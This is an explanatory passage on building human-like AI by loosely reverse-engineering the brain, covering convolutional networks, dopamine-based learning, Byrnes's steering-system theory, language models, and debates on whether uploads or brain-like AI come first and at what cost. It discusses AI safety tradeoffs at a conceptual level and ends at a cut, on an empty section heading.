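Behaviour is an especially poor guide to what systems in the middle of the range experience. A language model trained on someone's letters could describe that person's back pain convincingly without having anything like the brain processes that cause pain. It might have experiences of some other kind, but the imitation would not be evidence of them. A partial emulation that did have those processes might be unable to report anything. If functionalists are right, the scales that grade a model's inner workings are a better guide than those that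 grade its behaviour. Under integrated information theory, neither kind of scale would be much use for programs on ordinary chips. A cautious laboratory could give extra protection to any model with working circuits for pain or fear, including models that produce no language.

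## Building human-like AI from a loose understanding of the brain

Most of the partial copies described so far depend on scans or recordings of particular brains. Loose reverse engineering depends mainly on what neuroscientists know about brains in general, and it produces brain-like AI that contains nobody's memories.

### What engineers copy and what the program learns

The method has four steps:

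1. Identify what a brain system computes, such as which objects are in view.
2. Work out its learning rule and its rough wiring.
3. Build an artificial version, using whatever mathematics runs well on computers.
4. Train it on data or experience, so that it learns its own content.

An emulation has to reproduce a circuit's mechanism, but this method only has to reproduce what the circuit is useful for. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes illustrates the difference with a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. After decades of work on its wiring and chemistry, researchers still cannot fully explain how it produces its rhythms, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

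The example is convenient because everyone agrees on what that circuit does. Byrnes thinks the neocortex also has a clear enough function, which is to learn patterns, predict what comes next and choose actions that bring reward. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where many instincts are located. Evolution might have kept an instinct that helped in 500 kinds of situation and did harm in 499 others, and no simple description would capture it.

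The method needs far less scanning than an upload because it leaves out everything a person has learned. Storing an upload's synapses takes about 5 petabytes, while the human genome, which specifies the brain's learning machinery, holds less than a gigabyte. On this rough measure, an upload has to copy more than five million times as much information. Engineers would still want maps of how brain areas connect and detailed scans of a few typical circuits, but they wouldn't need to scan every synapse in a brain.

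The comparison shows how much researchers can avoid copying, but it doesn't measure how hard the rest is to work out. A genome is not a readable design for a brain. Researchers would also have to produce the learned content by training the system instead of scanning a brain.

Engineers have some reason to expect the learning machinery to be simpler than what it produces. Artificial neural networks use fairly simple learning algorithms, but the trained networks are so complicated that their developers struggle to interpret them. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series, Byrnes argues that brains are similar. He thinks the cortex, cerebellum and striatum (a structure involved in learning from reward) produce nothing useful early in life and become useful only by learning.

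Many scientists disagree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks. Others compare a newborn's brain to a network that evolution has already partly trained. If they are right, engineers would also have to recover this inherited structure or make up for it with more training. That would make the work harder, but all humans would share this structure, so engineers still wouldn't need to copy a particular person's brain.

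Byrnes's most specific evidence comes from circuits that seem to mix their inputs at random. If signals are mixed in a huge number of ways, some of the combinations are likely to be useful, and a single trainable layer of synapses can pick those out. Genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in one such circuit, the mushroom body. If the wiring is random, the genome cannot specify what each cell's signal will mean, so the cells downstream have to learn it. This is good evidence about the mushroom body and suggestive evidence about the cerebellum, which has a similar layout. It is weaker evidence about the cortex, where only some areas have cells thought to work this way.

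### Visual cortex and convolutional networks

Computer vision is the clearest success of loose reverse engineering. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces it to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made from the visual cortex of cats in the mid-20th century. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a light or dark bar at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to a bar at one angle, but in several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

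Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at a Japanese broadcaster's laboratory, turned this into a working program. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network with layers of "S-cells", which detect the same small feature at every point in an image. Each is followed by a layer of "C-cells", which respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells has detected the feature. The pair of layers then repeats, so later cells respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The network learned from repeated exposure to patterns, without labels. Fukushima reported that each pattern eventually activated just one cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared and even if its size or shape changed slightly.

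Modern convolutional networks use the same two operations. A filter, which is a small grid of weights w, slides across the image I and produces a number at each position:

a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j) × I(x + i, y + j))

The sum runs over the positions i, j in the filter, and b is an adjustable constant. The network then keeps only the largest value of a in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling.

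For example, suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the filter is (−1, +1) and b is 0. The output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Pooling the third and fourth positions gives 1 in both cases, so the next layer receives the same signal even though the edge has moved.

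A convolutional network learns its filters from data instead of having engineers choose them. In 1989 a small one learned to read handwritten digits through backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. The approach took off in 2012, when a much larger network, AlexNet, easily beat its rivals in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers, and was trained on 1.2 million images (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). On an earlier version of the contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label 17% of the time.

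AlexNet's general layout came from biology, but the network learned its 60 million parameters from labelled photographs, and none were copied from a brain. Nobody had to scan even a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex to build it, and that much cortex has almost nine times as many synapses as AlexNet has parameters.

The network's learning rule did not come from the visual cortex either. Neuroscientists widely agree that real neurons cannot run backpropagation in its standard form, because error signals would have to travel backwards through connections that exactly match the forward ones. Some have proposed more realistic substitutes. Convolutional networks also use the same weights at every position, and a brain has no obvious way to copy one cell's synapses to all the others. So this success came from copying the rough wiring, which is half of what step 2 requires.

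Neuroscientists later used artificial networks to study the brain. In 2014 researchers showed the same pictures to macaque monkeys and to artificial networks, and used the activity of the artificial units to predict the activity of the monkeys' neurons. The last layer best predicted a late stage of the monkeys' visual system, and the layer before it best predicted an earlier stage. Nobody had trained the networks to match neurons, so this was better evidence of a real similarity than the layout borrowed from the brain was. Other researchers used such networks to design strange images that made real neurons fire above their normal rates.

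### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

In the case of dopamine, much of the influence went from AI to neuroscience. Psychologists had found that animals learn most when something surprises them. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into temporal-difference learning, in which a program predicts future reward and corrects each prediction as soon as it has a better one.

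Let V be the reward the program expects from its current situation onwards. After each step, it calculates an error, δ:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

It then updates the earlier prediction:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × δ

Here r is the reward just received, γ sets how much less a later reward counts, and α sets how fast the program learns. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected. The program can learn before the final outcome, because a change in its own expectations is enough to produce an error.

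Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Before the light comes on, the program predicts a reward of 0, because nothing signals when the light will come.

| Trial | Reward expected once the light is on | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
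| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Juice then withheld | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light as the program learns, and turns negative if the juice doesn't arrive. Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern when he recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. After training they fired at the signal that predicted it, and they fired less than usual if the juice didn't follow. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons broadcast a temporal-difference error to the rest of the brain.

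Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program as partly an echo of dopamine-based learning. The resemblance is real, but computer scientists had the algorithm, and had used it in a strong backgammon program, before anyone matched it to dopamine. The brain's contribution was evidence that the method was worth pursuing. In 2020, a DeepMind team found signs that dopamine neurons in mice use a newer version of the algorithm, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average.

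Real reward signals are also more varied than the formula suggests. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the mushroom body. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor. This error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. An engineer who copied only the formula would have a good learning rule but would still have to decide what to reward the program for.

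### Plans for a whole mind

Vision and reward learning are parts of a brain. Three authors have proposed architectures for the whole thing.

In the earliest and most schematic of these plans, *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (Albus, 2007) suggested copying the brain at the level of functional units. Each unit is a small patch of cortex together with the parts of the thalamus beneath it. It stores a "frame", a record with slots for an object's attributes and pointers to related records. A unit for a dog might record its size and position and point to other units for its owner and its bark. In areas that control behaviour, the units would set goals and make plans. Albus thought that the next generation of parallel computers might be able to run a model of the human brain at this level. The plan relied on the hypothesis that patches of cortex work like database records. If they do, the model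 could leave out most of the brain's detail.

Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who turned to neuroscience, also starts from small patches of cortex. His 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* proposes that each of roughly 150,000 cortical columns learns its own models of objects. A column combines each sensation with its location on the object, so a column that receives signals from one fingertip can learn the shape of a cup as the finger moves. Columns with different information then vote on what the object is. If all columns follow the same procedure, engineers could work out how one operates and build many copies.

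In *Two subsystems*, another part of his series, Byrnes divides the brain by function into a large learning system and a smaller, innate steering system. The learning system, which he puts at more than 90% of the brain's volume, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, controls reflexes and sends the learning system its reward signals. A squirrel's cortex may learn in a similar way to a person's, but the squirrel is rewarded for burying nuts rather than for winning respect.

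The innate system needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome cannot attach this reaction to neurons in the visual cortex, because it does not specify which of them will come to represent birds. A separate circuit in the brainstem detects the shape instead.

This leaves the problem of how innate circuits can respond to things that did not exist when they evolved, such as a professional reputation. Byrnes proposes that the learning system contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one innate reaction. An assessor starts with connections from many learned patterns and keeps those that help it predict. After enough experience, remembering a mistake made in front of an admired colleague can trigger shame, although the innate circuits have no concept of a colleague. Asterisk is sympathetic to the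 theory but says it is not fully worked out, either as biology or as an algorithm.

Counts of cell types give the division some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed atlases that sort mouse brain cells by which genes are active. Learning areas such as the cortex and cerebellum contain enormous numbers of neurons but are built from much the same cell types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have fewer neurons but far more types, many found in only one small region. Chen and Macosko suggest that learning areas evolve to be larger by repeating an existing design, while new drives and reflexes evolve through new cell types.

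They credit Byrnes with inspiring this interpretation, so the atlas data are independent support for his theory but the interpretation is not. The match is also imperfect, because the thalamus has many cell types but is not on their list of steering areas. Still, the data bear on how much work the method would take. If most of the brain's oddities are in its innate parts, engineers who copy only the learning areas could ignore many of them.

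### Have brain-based designs beaten ordinary ones?

Convolutional networks are still the best example of a brain-inspired design that improved AI, and their key idea dates from 1980. Newer designs have had more mixed results.

Hawkins's research group tested its first system based on cortical columns, called Monty, in 2025. Monty learns household objects by moving a sensor over them. The group reported that Monty could learn new objects without forgetting old ones, and that it needed less computation to learn than standard deep networks. Forgetting and heavy computation are real weaknesses of ordinary networks, but recognizing objects one at a time is a small part of what a mind does.

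The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on the different speeds at which brain areas work. It scored 32% on the hidden puzzles of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, which was remarkable for a model with only 27 million parameters. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it came within about five percentage points of the original model's score. Most of the gain came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly, not from the two brain-inspired modules.

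That comparison is needed whenever a brain-inspired system does well, because the success may come from its training data, its size or ordinary engineering. Researchers can only find out whether the feature borrowed from the brain helped by testing the system without it. Networks built from connectomes, such as the fly vision model described earlier, have so far been more useful for explaining brains than for improving AI.

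### What "human-like" can mean

A system can resemble people in its architecture, behaviour, errors or motives, and a close match in one does not guarantee a match in the others. Convolutional networks have an architecture that partly resembles the visual cortex, but by 2020, tests of the resemblance had given mixed results. According to Lindsay, the networks passed about half of a set of tests based on human vision experiments. They tended to confuse the same categories as people and monkeys did, but their errors did not predict which individual images people and monkeys would find hard. Blur and visual noise usually affected the networks more than people, and the networks relied too much on texture and too little on shape.

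Researchers also compare activity inside the brain and the network. One method fits the activity of artificial units to recordings from neurons and tests the fit on new images. Another compares which images each system treats as similar. For every pair of images in a set (4,950 pairs for 100 images), researchers measure how differently the brain responds to the two images, do the same for the network, and check whether the two lists of numbers correlate.

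*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that networks that recognize objects more accurately no longer predict neurons' responses better, as they had for years. In one set of recordings from monkeys, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, then worsened as accuracy rose further. The best networks at about 70% accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

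The team found the same reversal in other recordings. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 recognized objects about as well as people and four did better. Yet one of those four, from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

A third comparison suggests why. People marked the parts of each image they thought were important for recognizing the object, and the researchers worked out which pixels the networks relied on. The most accurate networks often used backgrounds or even watermarks. When the team trained networks to use the features people had marked, the networks' decisions became more human-like and their activity matched that of monkey neurons more closely. So human-like vision is still possible in an artificial network, but developers can no longer expect it to emerge just from improving accuracy. These results cover only vision, and mostly object recognition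 in still photographs.

### Language models as a rival route

Language models became human-like in some ways without anyone copying a brain. Their human qualities come mainly from their training text, which people wrote. Human brains produce this text, so learning to predict it is a very indirect way of learning about brains. The models pick up human concepts, arguments and turns of phrase, along with descriptions of nearly every human motive.

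Some studies find that the resemblance extends to brain activity. In 2021 a team led by Martin Schrimpf reported that the better a language model was at predicting the next word, the better its internal activity predicted brain recordings of people reading or listening. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined this kind of result in 2024 and found that researchers had often put sentences from the same passage in both the training and the test sets. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring recordings look alike. A simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that language models resemble brains, though the finding doesn't rule out a resemblance.

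The most ambitious attempt to match human choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur was better than psychologists' specialized models at predicting the choices of people whose data was not used in training. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans better after this training than before.

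Critics reply that a model can predict people's choices without reaching them the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually recall about seven. Centaur simulates people very well within the range of experiments it learned from, but it has no internal limit that would make it forget as they do.

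Language models seriously weaken the claim that human-like AI requires copying the brain. For building a machine that can talk, reason and work with people, text has proved much more useful than neuroscience. Byrnes doubts that language models will reach general intelligence and expects AI researchers to converge on something more like the brain. The evidence so far is against him, since language models are among the strongest AI systems and no system built on his plan or Hawkins's comes close to them.

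Brains still learn in some ways that engineers would like to copy. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13, while large language models train on trillions, and people keep learning throughout their lives without a separate training phase. A better understanding of the brain's learning rules might help engineers build AI that learns from less data and keeps learning. This argument for loose reverse engineering is narrower but better than the claim that engineers can only learn how to build a capable mind by studying brains.

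### Does human thinking depend on living tissue?

A different objection applies to both routes. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. Her question is whether a computer could do what a brain does with a practical amount of resources, not whether it could do so in principle.

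Under her test, a system is practically independent of its material if some formal description of it can feasibly run on a fundamentally different material and accounts for everything the system is known to do. Artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A model of every important molecule might meet the second condition but would take far too much computing power to run.

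She thinks evolution made this conflict unavoidable. If someone signals by holding an arm either up or down, the arm carries one bit of information. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, it carries four bits, but the code then depends on how arms move and would be harder to transfer to something like a candle. Brains have always been short of energy, so evolution probably used whatever physical properties of living cells could carry information. A description that ignored those properties would miss some of what the brain does.

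Some philosophers disagree. Gualtiero Piccinini argues that artificial networks can perform computations similar enough to the brain's to shed light on it, and cites convolutional models of vision. Results from Linsley's team count against that example, since the match gets worse in the most accurate networks. But training on human feature maps improved the match without changing the hardware, so silicon probably did not cause the mismatch. Zoe Drayson replies that the physical properties of neurons affect how a brain computes, but that the computation itself does not depend on them. Chirimuuta answers that even if this is right in principle, it is little help if the alternative would take a data centre the size of Asia.

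Much of Chirimuuta's argument doesn't apply to loose reverse engineering, which doesn't try to account for everything a brain does. She accepts that artificial networks might have an "alien" form of intelligence, and her definition of human-like AI includes consciousness and understanding, which few engineers promise. The brain's energy efficiency also doesn't prove that every chemical detail matters to thought. Some details may save energy while doing a job that a computer can do in a cruder way.

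Crude methods can also be affordable. A brain runs on about 17 watts. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power would cost about $17 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is comparable to a low wage. Byrnes makes a similar estimate in the discussion below his essay on brain-inspired AI.

Chirimuuta's strongest point against the method is that changes in synapses depend on chemical processes that artificial networks omit. She links this omission to the large difference in learning speed between networks and animals. Loose reverse engineers hope to copy the brain's learning rule. If that rule depends on many interacting molecules and has no simpler equivalent, they could still build capable machines, as the history of backpropagation shows, but those machines would learn differently from brains.

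### Human ability without human motives

If engineers reproduce the brain's learning system, they could have a machine with human-level ability and none of the motives that usually come with it. Byrnes reaches this conclusion by sorting the possible contents of an innate steering system into three groups.

| Innate drives | Examples | Would developers include them? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps attention to people and speech | Yes, or the system would not learn enough |
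| Found in humans but not needed for intelligence | Sympathy, guilt, loyalty, hunger, fear of spiders | Probably not, unless they made a special effort |
| Not found in any animal | Raising a bank balance; designing a better solar cell | Probably, because these are the tasks they want done |

Developers have reason to add the first and third groups because both make the machine more useful. The second group is hard to copy because nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy or guilt. A machine could also be intelligent without these feelings.

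Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't need normal social instincts, citing highly capable people whose social instincts are very unusual. A person with little conscience may understand ethics well enough to answer any question about it and still not care. This shows that intelligence is independent of conscience to some degree. It is weaker evidence about a machine that lacks the entire second group of drives, because even people with little conscience have most human drives and grew up among other people.

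Hawkins draws a more comforting conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. He thinks the neocortex, like a map, has no goals of its own, and that troublesome drives come from older parts of the brain that he doesn't plan to copy. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but points out that it also wouldn't do anything. Anyone who wants a useful machine will have to give it goals, and if they leave out the human ones, they will have to choose others.

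Human motives are hard to add later because loose reverse engineering works least well on the parts of the brain that produce them. Engineers can replace a rhythm-making circuit with one line of code because they know what it is for, but an instinct shaped by thousands of situations that human ancestors faced may be impossible to summarize that way. Chen and Macosko expect that researchers will have to study the cells behind these drives type by type, without the shared circuit design that simplifies work on the cortex. Reverse engineering these parts may take nearly as much detail as emulation, though engineers could use typical human circuits instead of copying one person's.

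Training on human text offers a partial substitute. A brain-like system that read what people have written would learn what guilt is and when people feel it, and developers could reward it for acting accordingly. But it is possible to know about guilt without being moved by it, as Byrnes's example of people with little conscience shows. If his account of Thought Assessors is right, even a machine with an accurate copy of the innate drives would also need something like a human upbringing, because people come to feel shame or loyalty about particular things through years of experience with others.

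## Whether brain research leads to uploads or to brain-like AI first

An upload would have the sympathy and guilt of the person it copies, while brain-like AI might learn as well as a person but have no human motives. Which comes first therefore matters for safety. Most writers on the subject expect brain-like AI to come first because it takes less knowledge. An upload fails if any essential part of the brain is missing from the copy or copied wrongly, whereas engineers building brain-like AI can copy whichever parts researchers already understand and fill the gaps with ordinary software.

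A project that needs many discoveries will tend to finish after one that needs only a few of them. As an invented example, suppose an upload depends on ten pieces of knowledge, such as how synapses learn and how hormones act, and researchers have a 90% chance of working out each one by 2050. If the chances are independent, the probability of having all ten by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If brain-like AI needs only two of them, the probability of having both is 81%.

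In an article for The Conversation, Nick Bostrom predicted that emulation work would probably lead first to brain-like AI, then to crude emulations with distorted, roughly human minds, and only later to faithful uploads. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* suggests that uploads would never be a lasting stage, because something more effective would be available almost as soon as they existed.

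An upload with frozen synapses could not learn, so its builders would need the brain's learning rules, which are what builders of brain-like AI most want. If engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, uploads might come first instead.

### How Bostrom and Eth rank the three routes

According to Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Bostrom considers brain-like AI more dangerous than either uploads or AI designed from scratch. In The Conversation, Bostrom explains that developers could succeed in building brain-like AI without fully understanding it, much as a student can pass an exam by copying a classmate. He has the same objection to brute-force searches for intelligent programs. He prefers AI worked out mathematically from first principles, because its builders would have to understand it and might be able to prove how it would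 behave.

Today's language models don't fit this ranking well. Their developers trained huge networks on huge amounts of data, without copying the brain or deriving the models from first principles, and still struggle to explain how the models work. By Bostrom's test, these systems are closer to brute force than to mathematics, so AI designed from scratch has lost much of the advantage he gave it.

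Eth plotted the expected safety of AI against its similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first as designs become more brain-like, because brains are messy and it is hard to give a messy system the values you want. It rises steeply near an exact copy, because the copy has human values. The curve illustrates Eth's judgement and is not based on data. If Hanson is right that near-copies would mostly go mad, safety would start to rise only when the copy was almost exact.

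Eth and Bostrom disagree about whether uploads should come before advanced AI designed from scratch. According to Eth, Bostrom argues that AI designed from scratch will eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity will have to survive its arrival at some point, and introducing uploads first would add a second dangerous transition. Eth replies that uploads could make the later transition safer.

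The disagreement can be put as a sum. Let u be the risk of catastrophe from introducing uploads, a the risk from advanced AI if ordinary humans build it, and b the risk if uploads help. Uploads first is the safer order if:

u + (1 − u) × b < a

If u is 5% and a is 20%, b has to be below about 16%. Uploads would then have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth to offset the risk they add.

Eth thinks u is low because psychologists could screen uploads, and a bad one would start with roughly human abilities, which have never been enough for one person to take over the world. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is less optimistic, warning that fast, easily copied uploads could drive ordinary people out of the economy and might not be conscious.

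Eth also expects b to be low, because people would probably choose unusually ethical volunteers to upload, and the uploads would think much faster than other researchers. He relies on Hanson's estimate of about 1,000 times human speed. The hardware estimates described earlier allow about five times, which removes much of the speed advantage. Eth concedes that if market forces determine who gets copied, they will probably favour profitable workers over ethical ones.

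Eth recommended developing nanoscale neural probes, which would record electrical and chemical activity inside synapses throughout a living brain. Nobody has built such probes, and no existing instrument can make these recordings, so Eth thinks uploads are unlikely without the probes. Brain-like AI could probably be built without them, so better probes would help uploads catch up.

Probes would also help brain-like AI gain on AI designed from scratch. Eth thought this mattered less, because he expected AI designed from scratch to arrive at a quite different time from brain-like AI. He expected uploads and brain-like AI to arrive close together, so a gain of a few years is more likely to change which of those comes first.

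This proposal was reasonable in 2017 but is much less convincing now, because AI designed from scratch is so far ahead that speeding up uploads by a few years would probably not change which comes first. The proposal also had a weakness from the start, because probes that could record how synapses change during learning would reveal the rules needed to build brain-like AI.

### Does emulation research speed up AI?

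*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the argument about partial knowledge to object to the whole field. Its author thinks a finished upload could be extremely helpful, and might even prevent a catastrophe from AI. But a research programme would spend most of its time well short of that, producing what the author calls partial brain emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a method for copying a patch of cortex. AI companies would be better than brain researchers at finding uses for these. The author guesses that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that only near-complete success would do good.

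One reader replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would not turn into a superintelligence. The author answered that someone else could take the mouse model, enlarge its cortex and train it further, and also doubted that such a large project could keep its results secret. Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would make things worse, because training rewards whatever works, whether or not it is human-like.

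This case assumes that AI companies still have something important to learn from brains and that emulation research would find it first. The author cites Flourish as evidence of demand, a company with $500 million in funding where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Progress in language models has made the first assumption less likely, though not absurd, since people learn from far less data than the models do.

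Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at uploads would probably do harm, but he strongly supports mapping brains. In the comments on the essay, he argues that a map of the cortex mainly records what an animal knows, not how it learns. Thousands of small studies have already examined the cortex's repeated circuits, so AI developers would learn little more from a whole-brain map.

He thinks a map would be much more useful for studying innate drives, which depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Researchers carefully characterize about ten groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first, and so help researchers work out what makes people kind before anyone has to choose drives for a brain-like AI.

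Byrnes's case depends on his theory that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and on powerful AI having a place for human-like drives. It also depends on timing, because he imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040 or 2050. He gives somewhat less than even odds that general AI (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) is more than 20 years away. His opponent gives better than even odds, and would rather delay AI as long as possible than accept even a small acceleration in return for safety research.

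In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government fund a version of this plan. A new organization would spend $150 million over five years mapping the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so comparing the maps might show how reward circuits produce different social behaviour. They hope AI developers could use these circuits as a model, because training an AI on people's approval may change what it does without changing what it is trying to achieve.

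The budget allows $30 million per brain, less than a third of what Asimov Press estimates for one mouse. Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organization that launched it, so both have an incentive to be optimistic. It is also uncertain whether a map would lead to safer AI. Byrnes, who supports this kind of work, admits that a connectome won't directly show which cells are responsible for compassion.

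*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an analysis from 2026, puts a number on the possible harm. Its author assumes that neuroscience contributes a fraction F of AI progress and that emulation funding speeds this up in proportion to its size:

years of acceleration = F × funding / yearly spending on relevant neuroscience

The central estimate of F is 3%. An investment of $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, so it would bring AI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

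The 3% figure is based partly on the history of deep learning. The author lists 20 major advances and judges that two of them, the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, drew heavily on neuroscience. Five have a weak connection to it and 13 have none. The high estimate includes a 20% chance per decade that a hidden breakthrough in neuroscience speeds up AI by five years.

This estimate treats emulation research as average neuroscience. Opponents of emulation research would dispute that, because emulation researchers look for exactly the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. But even if F were 10% and each dollar were ten times as likely to help AI as a dollar spent on other neuroscience, $100 million would bring AI forward by less than a month.

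The larger problem is that $100 million would not produce an upload. On the same central assumptions, spending $10 billion would make AI arrive about two and a half months sooner, and a human emulation might cost several times that amount. So although small grants look nearly harmless, a programme large enough to succeed could noticeably speed up AI if it began before general AI existed.

### AI designed from scratch is far ahead

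Some researchers once took emulation seriously as a route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at conferences on general AI, 46% included whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

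The most cited researchers have been right so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, most of them in software.

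METR found that the time horizon was growing roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same pace early in 2026 and projected that it would slow that year or the next, but it had not slowed by November. Brain emulation has shown no comparable trend.

Given these results, uploads are very unlikely to come before general AI. Even Byrnes, who expects language models to stall, expects brain-like AI to come next. Current forecasts put uploads several decades away, unless AI does much of the work.

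The 2026 analysis estimates how long uploads would take if general AI arrived tomorrow. AI could make tracing neurons almost free, but it could not make cells grow or chemicals soak in much faster.

| Step | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3 to 12 months | Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature |
| Scanning and testing a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
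| Scanning a human | 2 to 4 months | Tissue preparation and imaging |

The steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. Seven months is very optimistic. A three-month human scan would need about 64,000 microscopes that combine speed and fine resolution in a way nobody has yet achieved. If the team then discovered that it had failed to record an essential protein, it couldn't rescan the brain, because the first scan would have destroyed it. The analysis's summary more cautiously suggests that uploads might follow general AI by several years.

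### What an hour of an emulated person would cost

One of the main hopes for uploads is to copy a few trusted people many times and have the copies supervise AI or work on making it safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that each of the 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips needed for one emulation rents for about $2 an hour.

| Chips | Cost per hour | Cost per hour of thought at five times human speed |
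|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 20,000 (central estimate) | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |

Buying the chips would be cheaper than renting them. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips cost $600 million, or about $17,000 an hour over four years of constant use. If each draws a kilowatt, including cooling, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $2,000 an hour. The total, excluding buildings, networking and staff, is about $19,000 an hour, or roughly half the rental price.

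A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so at rental prices an hour of an emulated expert's thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much. The supply of chips would also limit the number of emulations. The analysis projects that by the end of 2026 the world will have AI computing capacity equal to 40 million H100s. One percent of that could run 20 emulations, which would do the work of only about 100 people even at five times human speed.

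Whether uploads would cost less than human labour depends heavily on the date. If computing prices fall tenfold every 6.4 years, as in the 2008 roadmap's slow trend, $40,000 an hour would fall to about $15 by 2048. Memory may get cheaper more slowly, but uploads in the late 2040s could still cost less than the people they copy. Cost is therefore a good reason not to rely on uploads in the next decade, but a weak one after that.

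The comparison with AI is worse for uploads, and it is unlikely to improve because cheaper chips help both. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. The chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needs 100 chips. Developers might compress emulations into networks that cost less to run, but they can also design AI for the task without the inefficiencies of a brain.

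### Trust, values and enhancement

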